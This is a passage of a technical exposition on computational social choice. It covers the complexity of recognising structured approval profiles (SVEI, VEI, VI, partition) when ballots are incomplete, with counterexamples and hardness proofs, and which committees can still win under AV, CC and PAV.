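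Structure does make the proportionality degree easier to compute. In *The Complexity of Proportionality Degree in Committee Elections*, Janeczko and Faliszewski (2022) proved that on general profiles it is NP-hard even to decide whether an ℓ-cohesive group exists, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can check a committee's degree unless P = NP. They found that many of the problems they studied can be solved in polynomial time under candidate interval (CI) and voter interval (VI) preferences.

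Under CI, for example, one can assume that the ℓ candidates a group shares are neighbours on the line. For each run of ℓ neighbours, one takes the voters who approve the whole run. If there are at least ℓ·*n*/*k* of them, those who approve the fewest committee members form the worst-off group, and their average is easy to compute.

This measures a given committee, but finding a committee with a high degree means searching through many. On general profiles, it is NP-complete to decide whether some committee gives every cohesive group an average of at least one.

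### Committees that waste no seats

A committee is Pareto optimal if no other committee of the same size gives every voter at least as many approved members and some voter more. A committee can fail this test even if no single swap improves it. Suppose the ballots are {x, p}, {x, q}, {y, p}, {y, q} and {p}, and there are two seats. The committee {x, y} gives the last voter no approved member, while {p, q} gives all five voters one. Yet no candidate dominates another, so no single swap improves {x, y}. On general profiles, no polynomial-time algorithm can check Pareto optimality unless P = NP.

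*Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* proves that under CI and VI, a committee is Pareto optimal exactly when no candidate outside it dominates a member. With 100 candidates and ten seats, checking this takes 900 comparisons instead of trillions. The reason is easiest to see under VI. If no single outside candidate dominates a member, several of them can make up for that member only by dividing the member's stretch of approvers between them, so they would take up more seats than they free.

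One can therefore build an optimal committee one seat at a time by always adding a candidate whom no remaining candidate dominates. The same paper combines this with an existing greedy method for proportional committees. For ℓ = *k*, *k* − 1, …, 1, the method adds any candidate with at least ℓ·*n*/*k* approvers who each have fewer than ℓ approved members so far. The final committee is both proportional and Pareto optimal if one picks the most-approved candidate whenever several qualify and fills any leftover seats with the most-approved candidates. PAV winners also have both properties, but computing them requires linear programming, while the greedy method requires only counting.

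Proportional rules sometimes fail this test. Under Rule X, every voter gets the same budget, and voters pool their money to buy members they approve. Pierczyński and Skowron describe an election with 42 voters and 14 seats that is both CI and VI. With unlucky tie-breaking, Rule X elects a committee that gives every voter one fewer approved member than another committee would.

### Majorities that reject their own decisions

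When people vote yes or no on several issues, following the majority on each issue can produce a package that most voters dislike. Suppose there are five voters and three proposals. Three voters each support a different single proposal, and the other two support all three. Every proposal then passes by three votes to two, but the first three voters disagree with two of the three results, so a majority would prefer to reject everything.

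In Anscombe's paradox, the package made up of the majority's choice on each issue loses a majority vote to its exact opposite. In the broader Ostrogorski's paradox, it loses to some other package. Baharav and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether there is a package that loses to no other, even if all issues count equally.

The single-switch condition (CEI after rewording some issues) rules out both paradoxes only if all voters weight the issues identically. Suppose v1 opposes only the first of three proposals, v2 only the second and v3 only the third. This profile is single-switch because, after the wording of the second proposal is reversed, v1 supports only the last one, v2 supports all three and v3 supports only the first. Each original proposal passes by two votes to one. With equal weights, each voter agrees with two of the three results.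 But if each voter gives 60% of the weight to the proposal they oppose and 20% to each of the others, all three voters would prefer to reject all three proposals.

Even then, large majorities protect against Anscombe's paradox. Baharav and colleagues extend a rule by Wagner and show that the paradox cannot occur if the majority side holds, on average, at least three quarters of the weight. For Ostrogorski's paradox, their result requires voters to share the same weights and at least three quarters of them to agree on each issue.

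Without such majorities, if all voters give the issues the same weights, there is always a compromise package that has at least as many supporters as opponents and follows the majority on issues that together carry more than half of the total weight. But if voters use even two different sets of weights, every package with that much support can be arbitrarily far from the majority decisions.

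## Can partly known ballots still turn out to be structured, and must they?

The algorithms described so far assume that every voter has judged every candidate, but real ballots often have gaps. Judging a long list takes effort, and, as Terzopoulou and colleagues note, some voters may not have formed an opinion yet when asked.

Suppose an association wants to elect a committee with PAV and has collected only some of the approvals. Before collecting the rest, it wants to know whether a fast algorithm will be able to find the winners. If every completion of the profile is VI, the polynomial-time algorithms for VI profiles will work whatever the missing answers are. If no completion is VI, those algorithms won't apply. If only some completions are VI, whether they apply depends on the missing answers.

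Voters may not hold the opinions that a structured completion gives them, so the committee that wins under it may be wrong for their actual ballots. The tests matter more for a dynamic program, which needs an order first, than for Peters's integer program, which the association could simply try.

Terzopoulou and colleagues reported that deciding whether a profile is possibly SVEI, possibly VEI or possibly PART takes polynomial time, while the same problem for VI is NP-complete. Their results for SVEI and VI are correct, but the polynomial-time claims for VEI and PART are false unless P = NP. No correction seems to have appeared. They also left open how hard it is to decide whether a profile is necessarily VI, and this problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The arguments for the VEI, PART and necessarily VI results don't come from a published paper, but they are short enough to check by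 hand.

### Arrows between voters

In an SVEI profile, the voters can be put in a single order in which every candidate's approvers come before the voters who reject that candidate. So if voter u is known to approve a candidate whom voter v is known to reject, u must come before v. If we draw an arrow from u to v for every such pair, the incomplete profile has an SVEI completion exactly when the arrows contain no cycle.

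If there is an SVEI completion, all arrows point forward along its order, so they can't form a cycle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, repeatedly picking a voter with no incoming arrow from the remaining voters gives an order in which every arrow points forward. For each candidate, all known approvers then come before all known rejecters. Replacing each "?" before the last known approver with 1, and every other "?" with 0, gives an SVEI completion.

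Terzopoulou and colleagues illustrate the problem with this profile:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | ? | ? | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| d | ? | ? | ? | 0 |

Candidate a gives an arrow from v4 to v1. Candidate b gives arrows from v3 to each of the others, and c gives arrows from v1 and v3 to v2. Candidate d has no known approver and gives none. The only order that respects all the arrows is v3, v4, v1, v2:

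| | v3 | v4 | v1 | v2 | Completed row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 1 0 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| c | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| d | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 0 0 0 0 |

The paper uses the row 1 0 0 0 for d, which works equally well. Its final matrix still has a "?" in row c, which must be a 1 because v4 is between two voters who approve c.

Before it draws the arrows, the published algorithm tries both values in each unknown cell and checks whether either creates the forbidden pattern 10 / 01. If only one value does, it enters the other, and if both do, it reports that no completion exists. It repeats this pass *mn* times, which takes on the order of *m*<sup>3</sup>*n*<sup>3</sup> steps. The arrows alone are enough, however, and they can be stored compactly by adding a point for each candidate, with links to it from the candidate's known approvers and from it to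 the known rejecters. The drawing then has at most one link per known entry, so a search for cycles takes O(*mn*) time.

A cycle can involve more than two candidates:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | ? |
| b | ? | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | ? | 1 |

The arrows form a cycle from v1 to v2 to v3 and back to v1, so no completion is SVEI, even though the known entries of any two rows are compatible with SVEI. An incomplete profile can therefore violate SVEI without the violation showing up in any two rows, which cannot happen in a complete profile.

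Before the problem came up in voting, *Matrix sandwich problems* (1998), by Martin Golumbic, studied which matrices with unknown entries can be filled in so that they have the Ferrers property. This property, called SVEI in voting, means that the rows and columns can be sorted so that the 1s form a staircase.

### Voter intervals

Under VI, the known answers about a candidate can restrict the order of voters only if they include at least two approvals and one rejection. Suppose y and z approve a candidate, x rejects that candidate, and everyone else's answer is unknown. A candidate's approvers must be consecutive in a VI order, so x can't stand between y and z. Any other order works for this candidate, because everyone from y to z can approve and everyone else can reject.

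A profile made up of such rows is possibly VI exactly when there is an order of the voters that satisfies a list of conditions of the form "x is not between y and z". This is the Non-Betweenness problem. Guttmann and Maucher (2006), in *Variations on an Ordering Theme with Constraints*, prove that it is NP-complete by a reduction from the older Betweenness problem, whose conditions demand that one item stand between two others. For v2 to stand between v1 and v3, it is enough that v1 is not between v2 and v3, and that v3 is not between v1 and v2. Two rows express this:

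| | v1 | v2 | v3 | all other voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |

Any list of betweenness conditions can be turned into a profile with two candidates per condition, and this profile has a VI completion exactly when some order meets all the conditions. The problem is in NP because a proposed completion and order can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete even if only three voters have judged each candidate.

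Terzopoulou and colleagues take this result from Klinz, Rudolf and Woeginger (1995), *Permuting matrices to avoid forbidden submatrices*, a survey of when one can rearrange a matrix so that it avoids given patterns. In *Complexity and algorithms for graph and hypergraph sandwich problems*, Golumbic and Wassermann (1998) proved the same for matrices with unknown entries in general, with applications in databases and DNA mapping in mind. They also proved it for circular ones, so it is NP-complete to decide whether incomplete ballots could fit on a circle. Similarly, Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2020) report in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* that one can recognise complete single-peaked rankings in linear time, but that the problem becomes NP-complete when the rankings have gaps.

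The only difficulty is finding an order of the voters. Once an order is given, each candidate can be checked separately, because the order fails only if a known rejecter of a candidate stands between two known approvers. Some research avoids the search by assuming the structure from the start. For example, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026), in *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, place voters and candidates on a line and ask how fair a committee can be when voters judge only some of the candidates.

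### Flipping rows for extremal intervals

Under VEI, each candidate's approvers are at one end of the voter ordering. If they are at the right end, flipping the candidate's row (exchanging 0s and 1s and leaving each "?" alone) puts the 1s at the left end. A profile is therefore VEI exactly when flipping some of its rows makes it SVEI. The same holds for possibly VEI and possibly SVEI, so the task is to find which rows to flip.

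The algorithm of Terzopoulou and colleagues looks for two relations between rows:

- Two rows match if one voter approves both candidates and another rejects both. Then one must flip both rows or neither.
- Two rows contradict each other if one voter approves only the first candidate and another approves only the second. Then one must flip exactly one of them.

Both rules follow from the SVEI pattern, because breaking either one leaves two rows that contradict each other. The algorithm starts with each row in its own group and merges two groups whenever a row in one matches or contradicts a row in the other, flipping a whole group where necessary. If two rows in the same group still contradict each other at the end, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise it runs the SVEI test on the flipped profile and uses the resulting order for the original profile.

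The paper's example has five candidates and six voters:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 |
| b | ? | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| d | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

Rows a and d match because of v5 and v6, and b and c match because of v4 and v3. Row c contradicts e because of v1 and v4, and it contradicts d because of v1 and v2. All five rows therefore end up in one group, in which b and c have to be flipped if a, d and e are not. After the flip, the arrows allow the order v1, v5, v3, v2, v4, v6. With the original rows restored, the profile has this completion:

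| | v1 | v5 | v3 | v2 | v4 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Terzopoulou and colleagues state that the algorithm always gives the right answer and that the merging takes on the order of *m*<sup>4</sup>*n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

### A profile on which the algorithm fails

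In the profile with the cycle, a is (1, 0, ?), b is (?, 1, 0) and c is (0, ?, 1). Two rows can match or contradict each other only if at least two voters have judged both candidates. Any two of these rows have only one such voter, so the algorithm merges nothing and flips nothing. It then runs the SVEI test on the unchanged profile, finds that either value for the first unknown cell creates the forbidden pattern, and reports failure.

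But the profile does have a VEI completion:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The approvers of a and b are at the left end and those of c at the right. The algorithm could have found this completion by flipping row c, which reverses the arrow from v3 to v1 and breaks the cycle. It did not flip the row because the known entries do not link c to any other row.

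The proof in the paper goes wrong at its last step. It shows that the algorithm leaves no two rows that contradict each other, and concludes that the flipped profile is possibly SVEI. This inference is valid for complete profiles but not for incomplete ones, because a cycle of arrows can run through three or more rows even when no two of them contradict each other.

In a complete profile, flipping one row that contains both a 0 and a 1 also determines what to do with all other such rows. Each row represents a candidate. If no voter approves both of two candidates, each has an approver who rejects the other, so their rows contradict each other. They also contradict each other if no voter rejects both, because each candidate then has a rejecter who approves the other. In all remaining cases, the rows match. All such rows therefore end up in one group. Gaps remove some of these links, and the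 algorithm then has to choose which rows to flip.

### Why a small repair won't do

Trying every possible choice would fix the algorithm, but the number of choices can be exponential, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. To see why, suppose that in one row x approves the candidate, y and z reject them, and all other entries are unknown. Under VEI, the approvers must be at one end of the voter order, so x must come before both y and z or after both. If x comes before both, the row can be completed by having everyone up to and including x approve the candidate and everyone after x reject them. If x comes after both, the same works from the other end. The row can therefore be completed exactly when x is not between y and z.

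Rows with one known 1 and two known 0s encode Non-Betweenness under VEI, just as rows with two 1s and one 0 do under VI. The problem is again in NP, because one can check a completion in polynomial time. Deciding whether a profile is possibly VEI is therefore NP-complete, even if only three voters have judged each candidate. Terzopoulou and colleagues' claim that this can be decided in polynomial time would imply P = NP.

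The same row is harmless under SVEI, where it requires x to come before both y and z. Guttmann and Maucher classified ordering problems with conditions on three items. Three items can be ordered in six ways, and a condition can allow any subset of these orders, which gives 64 types of condition. After merging types that differ only by renaming the items or reversing the order, they found six that are easy and seven that are NP-complete. For example, requiring x to come first of the three is easy, because sorting along the arrows solves it, but requiring x to come first or last is NP-complete.

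The sorting test for complete VEI profiles doesn't help here either, because the distance between two ballots is unknown if one of them is incomplete.

### Small elections

NP-completeness does not rule out efficient methods for cases where some part of the election is small. If *u* entries are unknown, one can run the linear-time test for complete profiles on all 2<sup>u</sup> completions, which means 1,024 tests for ten unknown entries. For these domains, this answers a question Terzopoulou and colleagues raise at the end of their paper about what happens when the number of unknown entries is limited.

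The flipping algorithm is still useful when there are few candidates. If its merging stage ends with *g* groups and no contradiction inside any of them, one can run the cycle test on every combination of flipped and unflipped groups. Flipping every row only reverses the order of the voters, so one group can stay as it is, which leaves 2<sup>g−1</sup> combinations. The profile with the cycle has three groups and therefore four combinations. Leaving all rows alone fails, but the other three combinations work. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 524,288 tests, and often far fewer, because every match or contradiction between two groups halves the number.

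If there are few voters, a dynamic program can build the order from left to right. Under VI, a voter cannot come next if they reject a candidate that both a placed voter and an unplaced voter are known to approve. Under VEI, the same rule also applies with approval and rejection swapped. Whether a voter can come next depends on which voters have been placed, but not on their order. The program therefore only needs to record, for each set of voters, whether they can form the left part of a valid order. With 20 voters there are about a million such sets, compared with more than two quintillion orders.

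### Partition profiles and the demand for a 1

A partition (PART) profile must avoid the pattern 01 / 11 and have a 1 in every row and every column. Terzopoulou and colleagues cite Golumbic for an algorithm that decides in O(*mn*) time whether an incomplete profile is possibly PART, meaning that its unknown entries can be filled in to give a partition profile.

A single pass through the matrix is enough to find a completion that avoids the pattern, if one exists. In a matrix without the pattern, two voters who approve the same candidate must have identical ballots. Known approvals therefore group voters and candidates into clusters, whose members are connected directly or through a chain of such approvals. All voters in a cluster must approve all its candidates. If a voter is known to reject a candidate in their own cluster, no completion avoids the pattern. Otherwise, filling the gaps inside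 clusters with 1s and all other gaps with 0s avoids it.

But the result can have empty rows and columns. The smallest example has two candidates and two voters:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | ? |
| b | ? | 0 |

Filling both gaps with 0 avoids the forbidden pattern but leaves v2 with no approved candidate and b with no approver. A partition profile allows neither. Since v2 can only approve a, and only v1 can approve b, v1 must approve both a and b while v2 approves only a, which is the forbidden pattern. The profile therefore has no PART completion, although it passes the pattern test.

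With both demands in place, the problem is NP-complete. The proof uses monotone satisfiability, in which every clause is either positive or negative. A positive clause, such as "x or y", requires at least one of its variables to be true, and a negative clause, such as "not x or not y", requires at least one to be false. Monotone satisfiability is as hard as general satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, because in any formula one can replace "not x" with a new variable x′ and add the clauses "x or x′" and "not x or not x′", which force x′ to be the opposite of x.

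Turn the clauses into a profile as follows:

- Each variable becomes a candidate and a voter, and the voter approves that candidate. The voters of different variables reject each other's candidates.
- Each positive clause becomes a candidate. The voters of the variables in the clause have not judged this candidate, and all other voters reject them.
- Each negative clause becomes a voter. This voter has not judged the candidates of the variables in the clause, and rejects all others.

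In particular, every voter who stands for a negative clause rejects every candidate who stands for a positive clause. For the two clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y", the profile is:

| | voter x | voter y | voter "not x or not y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| candidate x | 1 | 0 | ? |
| candidate y | 0 | 1 | ? |
| candidate "x or y" | ? | ? | 0 |

In a PART completion, each variable's candidate and voter belong to the same group, and different variables belong to different groups. A positive clause's candidate needs an approver, and a negative clause's voter must approve someone, so each must join the group of one of its clause's variables. No group can contain both a positive clause's candidate and a negative clause's voter, because that voter rejects that candidate, while everyone in a group approves all its candidates. Setting each variable to true if its group contains a positive clause's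 candidate, and to false otherwise, therefore satisfies every clause.

Conversely, suppose some truth assignment satisfies all clauses. Each positive clause can join the group of one of its true variables, and each negative clause the group of one of its false variables. No group receives both kinds of clause, so filling the remaining gaps with 0s gives a partition profile. In the example, setting x to true and y to false puts the candidate "x or y" in the group of x and the voter "not x or not y" in the group of y. The completed rows are 1 0 0, 0 1 1 and 1 0 0.

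The proof needs both demands, because the problem becomes easy again if every voter must approve someone but candidates may go without approvers. A voter with no known approvals can then join any cluster, or any single candidate without known approvers, unless they are known to reject a candidate in that group. Several such voters can choose independently, because each only has to be compatible with the candidates in the group they join. Choices conflict only when a new voter and a new candidate join the same group and the voter is known to reject the candidate.

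The stricter problem, which requires a 1 in every row and column, hardly matters for choosing a committee. Under a Thiele rule, neither a candidate without approvers nor a voter who approves nobody adds to any committee's score. The fast method for separate parties still works if one ignores both, so an organiser can use the O(*mn*) pattern test without that requirement.

### When structure is certain

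Deciding whether a profile necessarily has a structure tends to be easier than deciding whether it possibly has it. A completion lacks the structure if it contains even one obstruction, so showing that the structure is not certain only requires finding one obstruction that is consistent with the known entries. Showing that the structure is possible requires a completion that avoids all obstructions at once.

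For a domain defined by a finite list of forbidden patterns, a polynomial-time test can decide whether every completion of the ballots is in the domain. The test checks, for each submatrix the size of a pattern, whether the unknown entries can be filled in so that the pattern appears. Entries outside the submatrix don't matter, because they can't remove the pattern.

For SVEI, the pattern is 10 / 01. With unknown entries, Terzopoulou and colleagues list ten different 2 × 2 matrices that could turn into it, from the pattern itself to the matrix with four question marks. For two candidates c and d, the pattern can appear exactly when some voter might approve c and reject d, and a different voter might approve d and reject c. Comparing every pair of candidates voter by voter takes on the order of *m*<sup>2</sup>*n* steps. A profile can pass this test despite having gaps:

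| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | ? |
| b | 1 | ? | 0 |

Whether or not v2 approves b and v3 approves a, everyone who approves b also approves a. All four completions are SVEI, so AV, PAV, CC and MAV can all elect a when these two candidates compete for a single seat.

The test for VEI looks for the five forbidden patterns in the same way. The profile with the cycle of arrows is not necessarily VEI, because filling all three gaps with 0 produces 100 / 010 / 001, one of the five. But it is possibly VEI, because the other completion shown earlier is VEI. A computer can quickly check whether a profile is necessarily VEI, but unless P = NP, it can't in general quickly check whether a profile is possibly VEI.

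For PART, Terzopoulou and colleagues point out that the finite pattern again gives a polynomial-time test. In fact, the answer is always no if anything is missing. Every row and every column must contain a known 1, since otherwise some completion leaves it empty. Now suppose voter v's opinion of candidate c is unknown. Then c has some other known approver u, and v is known to approve some other candidate d:

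| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | ? |
| d | (u's opinion of d) | 1 |

If u approves d, then v can reject c. If u rejects d, then v can approve c. Both cases give three 1s and one 0, and if u's opinion of d is unknown, either can arise. Some completion therefore contains the forbidden pattern, so only a complete profile can be certain to be a partition.

### Voter intervals and three walks

The list of forbidden patterns for VI is infinite, so checking all small submatrices isn't enough. Tucker's other characterisation uses triples of voters instead of patterns and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

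Three voters form an asteroidal triple if any two of them are connected by a walk along approvals that uses no candidate the third approves. A complete profile is VI exactly when it has no asteroidal triple.

When ballots have gaps, one has to find out whether some completion contains such a triple of voters. Searching for the three walks separately, and filling each "?" with whatever value allows the walk, can give a wrong answer because two walks may require different values for the same entry. Suppose there is only one candidate, whom none of the three voters x, y and z has judged. There is a walk from x to y if both approve the candidate and z rejects them, and likewise for the other two pairs. But no completion allows all three walks, and a profile with one candidate is always VI.

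Such conflicts can occur only in the columns of x, y and z, at the ends of the walks. Each walk requires 1s along its way and 0s in only one column: z must reject every candidate on the walk from x to y, y every candidate on the walk from x to z, and x every candidate on the walk from y to z. All required 0s are therefore in these three columns. One can assume that no walk visits x, y or z in the middle. If a walk returns to one of its own ends, one can cut out the detour, and it can't visit the third voter, because that voter approves none of its candidates. The walks therefore require 1s in the three columns only at their ends.

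This gives an algorithm:

1. Choose three voters x, y and z.
2. For each of the three walks, choose its first and its last candidate, which may be the same one.
3. Enter the values that these choices require. For the walk from x to y, this means that x approves the first candidate, y approves the last one, and z rejects both. The other two walks work the same way. If one of these values contradicts a known entry or another choice, discard the choice.
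4. For each walk, search for a connection between its first and last candidate. The search may use every candidate who is not yet approved by the voter the walk has to avoid, and every voter except x, y and z. It may treat any remaining "?" in those other voters' columns as a 1.

If all three searches succeed for some choice, the profile has a completion that is not VI. This completion has 1s along the walks, and 0s wherever x, y or z has to reject a candidate on a walk. These entries never conflict. The other voters need only 1s. x, y and z need 1s only at the ends of the walks, and those were entered before the searches began, so no search could use a candidate who would need both a 1 and a 0 from the same voter. The remaining gaps can take any value, since they don't affect the three walks.

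Conversely, if some completion is not VI, Tucker's theorem gives a triple of voters and three walks in that completion. The algorithm eventually tries these voters with the end candidates of the walks, and all three searches succeed because the walks exist. So if no choice succeeds, every completion is VI.

There are at most *n*<sup>3</sup>*m*<sup>6</sup> choices, and each search takes at most O(*mn*) steps, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it is slow. With 20 candidates and 20 voters, there are 1,140 triples of voters and 64 million ways to choose the end candidates for each, or about 73 billion choices, although known entries rule out many of them early. For comparison, *Finding minimum Tucker submatrices* (Maňuch and Rafiey, 2014) cites an algorithm that finds a triple with the shortest walks in a complete matrix in time proportional to Δ*mn*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>3</sup>,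 where Δ is the largest number of approvers of any candidate. Gaps in the matrix make it necessary to guess the end candidates. Once the search has found a completion that is not VI, a method from *Efficient Algorithms for Finding Tucker Patterns* (Chauve, Stephen and Tamayo, 2012) can extract one of Tucker's forbidden matrices from it in linear time, together with the triple and its walks, as a proof that anyone can check.

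A small example shows what the answer is good for. Three voters have judged a and b, but nobody has judged c:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | ? | ? | ? |

Candidate a connects v1 with v2, and v3 rejects a. Candidate b connects v2 with v3, and v1 rejects b. The third walk exists if v1 and v3 approve c and v2 rejects c, which turns the profile into the smallest ring in Tucker's list. So the profile is possibly but not necessarily VI. The most useful voter to ask next is v2. If v2 approves c, the approvers of c are consecutive in the order v1, v2, v3 whatever v1 and v3 say, so every completion is VI. If v2 rejects c, whether the profile is VI still depends on v1 and v3.

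Swapping rows and columns extends all these results to orders of the candidates, so the results for VI also hold for CI, and those for VEI also hold for CEI. In the table, "polynomial" and "linear" describe a test's running time.

| Domain | Is some completion structured? | Is every completion structured? | Answers in Terzopoulou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEI | linear: look for a cycle of arrows | polynomial: one pattern | polynomial for both |
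| VEI | NP-complete | polynomial: five patterns | polynomial for both |
| VI (rows and columns as above) | NP-complete | polynomial: three voters and three walks | NP-complete; open |
| PART, with a 1 in every row and column | NP-complete | only if no entry is missing | polynomial for both |
| PART, empty rows and columns allowed | linear: look for a known 0 inside a cluster | polynomial: one pattern | not treated separately |

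## Which committees can still win when some approvals are unknown?

An organiser can use the tests for structure to learn whether a fast algorithm will work once all the answers are in, but not which committees can win. An organiser who has most of the ballots may also want to know which committees can no longer win, and whether any committee is already certain to win. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) studied both questions in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*. They call a committee possible if it wins in at least one completion, and necessary if it wins in all of them. As before, a tie for first place counts as a win.

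### Three kinds of gaps

In their models, each voter definitely approves some candidates, definitely rejects others, and may or may not approve the rest. The models differ in what the organiser knows about these unknown candidates:

- *Free gaps.* The organiser knows nothing, so the voter may approve any subset of them. This is the meaning the "?" has had so far.
- *Ranked gaps.* The organiser knows how the voter ranks them, but not where approval stops. A voter who approves one of them also approves everyone ranked above.
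- *Partly ranked gaps.* The organiser knows only some comparisons, for example because the voter once wrote that x is better than y. If the voter approves y, they also approve x.

Work on ranked gaps goes back to 2013, when Barrot, Gourvès and colleagues studied approval voting for voters whose rankings are public but whose approval cut-offs are not. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) addresses the same questions for voters whose positions, rather than approvals, are uncertain.

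A voter whose approvals of ten candidates are unknown has 1,024 possible ballots, but only 11 if those approvals must follow a known ranking of the ten. Ten voters with such rankings can still complete their ballots in about 26 billion ways.

Finding the winners is NP-hard for every Thiele rule except AV, even when the ballots are complete. Recognising possible and necessary committees would then be hard even if no approvals were missing, so Imber and colleagues hold the committee size *k* constant. With 100 candidates and three seats, for example, a computer can score all 161,700 committees.

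### Why approval voting and Chamberlin–Courant trade places

With a single seat, all three rules elect the most-approved candidate, and it is easy to tell who can still win. From two seats on, the difficulty of recognising a possible committee depends on the rule and on the kind of gap:

| Gaps | AV | CC | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete (left open by Imber and colleagues) |
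| ranked | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| partly ranked | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under AV, if unknown approvals can be filled in freely, a committee W of any size can win exactly when it wins in the completion where every voter approves all members of W they might approve and rejects all outsiders they might reject. This is the best completion for W because approving a member gives W one point and any other committee at most one, while approving an outsider gives W nothing.

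A ranking can make that completion impossible. Suppose there are two seats and five voters:

| Voter | Approves | Unknown, best first |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | nobody | c, a |
| v2 | nobody | c, a |
| v3 | nobody | d, a |
| v4 | b, c, e | none |
| v5 | b, d, e | none |

The committee {a, b} can win, but only in a tie. Candidate a needs at least two approvals to match e. If v1 and v2 both approve a, they also approve c, which gives c three approvals, more than b. So a must get the approval of v3 and of exactly one of v1 and v2, and the other must reject both a and c. All five candidates then have two approvals. If the gaps could be filled freely, the first three voters could all approve a and nobody else.

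The proof by Imber and colleagues uses a larger version of this conflict. They start from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given triples together contain every element exactly once. Each triple becomes a voter who ranks its three elements above a. They choose the other ballots so that a needs approval from many of these voters, while b loses to any element that two of them approve.

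Under CC, by contrast, rankings help. A voter gives each committee at most one point, so W gains nothing from a second approved member. If the voter has not yet approved a member of W, it is best for W if they approve everyone down to W's highest-ranked member. That gives W a point, and no other committee gains more than one. Again there is only one completion to check.

Free gaps leave open which member the voter approves, and that choice matters. Take two seats and three voters:

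| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | ? | 0 |
| b | ? | ? | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If v1 and v2 both approve a, {a, c} covers all three voters and {a, b} covers only two. If both approve b, {b, c} covers all three. {a, b} ties for first place only if one of them approves just a and the other just b, which happens in two of the sixteen completions. Rankings from v1 and v2 would settle whether {a, b} can win. It could if v1 ranked a first and v2 ranked b first, but not if both ranked a first.

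With many undecided voters and many rivals like c, it is computationally hard to choose between a and b for each voter. The proof uses a version of satisfiability in which one must pick elements so that each of several given triples contains exactly one of them. Each element becomes an undecided voter, who approves a if the element is picked and b otherwise. Each triple becomes a rival candidate whom all undecided voters approve except the three in the triple. Six more voters are added so that {a, b} survives against each rival only if exactly one of the three voters in that rival's triple approves a. The proof is for two seats, but it extends to any larger number by adding candidates who each have enough supporters of their own to be sure of a seat.

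Partly ranked gaps include both free and ranked gaps as special cases, so hardness results for either also apply to them. Imber and colleagues conclude that under partly ranked gaps, for every Thiele rule, deciding whether a committee can still win is NP-complete for some committee size.

### Proportional approval voting with free gaps

Imber and colleagues could not classify PAV with free gaps, and no later paper seems to have settled the case. The answer is that it is NP-complete, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. It rests on a conflict that already appears with six voters and two seats. Two voters approve a, reject c and have not judged b. One voter approves {a, c}, and three approve {b, c}. The PAV scores depend on how many of the two undecided voters approve b:

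| Undecided voters who approve b | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| one | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| both | 7 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

{a, b} can win only if exactly one of these voters approves b. Each approval of b adds half a point to {a, b}, where b would be the voter's second approved member, and a whole point to {b, c}, where b would be the first. It therefore helps {a, b} against {a, c} but hurts it against {b, c}. Under AV, {a, b} and {b, c} would each gain a whole point, and under CC, {a, b} would gain nothing.

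The general proof starts from Independent Set, like the hardness proof for PAV on complete ballots. Let *n* be the number of points in the network and *t* the number of unlinked points to be found, with *t* at most *n* − 2. The candidates are a, b and one for each link. Each point becomes a voter who approves a, has not judged b, and approves every link candidate except those of the point's own links. There are also voters with complete ballots:

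- *n* − 2 − *t* voters approve {a, b}.
- *n* − *t* + 1 voters approve b and all link candidates.
- 2*n* voters approve only a, 2*n* only b, and 2*n* all link candidates but neither a nor b.

Let B be the set of points whose voters approve b. For a link candidate ℓ, adding up the scores shows that

- {a, b} leads {a, ℓ} by (|B| − *t*)/2, and
- {a, b} leads {b, ℓ} by (1 − *e*)/2, where *e* is the number of ℓ's endpoints in B.

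The last group of voters ensures that no pair of link candidates beats {a, b}. So {a, b} wins exactly when B has at least *t* points and no link has both endpoints in B. A fast test for possible committees would therefore solve Independent Set.

With other numbers of voters, the same construction works for every rule where a second approved member is worth something, but less than the first. If the first few weights are equal, as in 1, 1, 1/2, adding candidates whom everybody approves uses up the equal weights. Together with the result for CC, this shows that, unless P = NP, AV is the only Thiele rule for which free gaps are harmless at every committee size.

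### Committees that have already won

Necessary committees are much easier to recognise. For a fixed committee size, Imber and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all Thiele rules and all three kinds of gaps.

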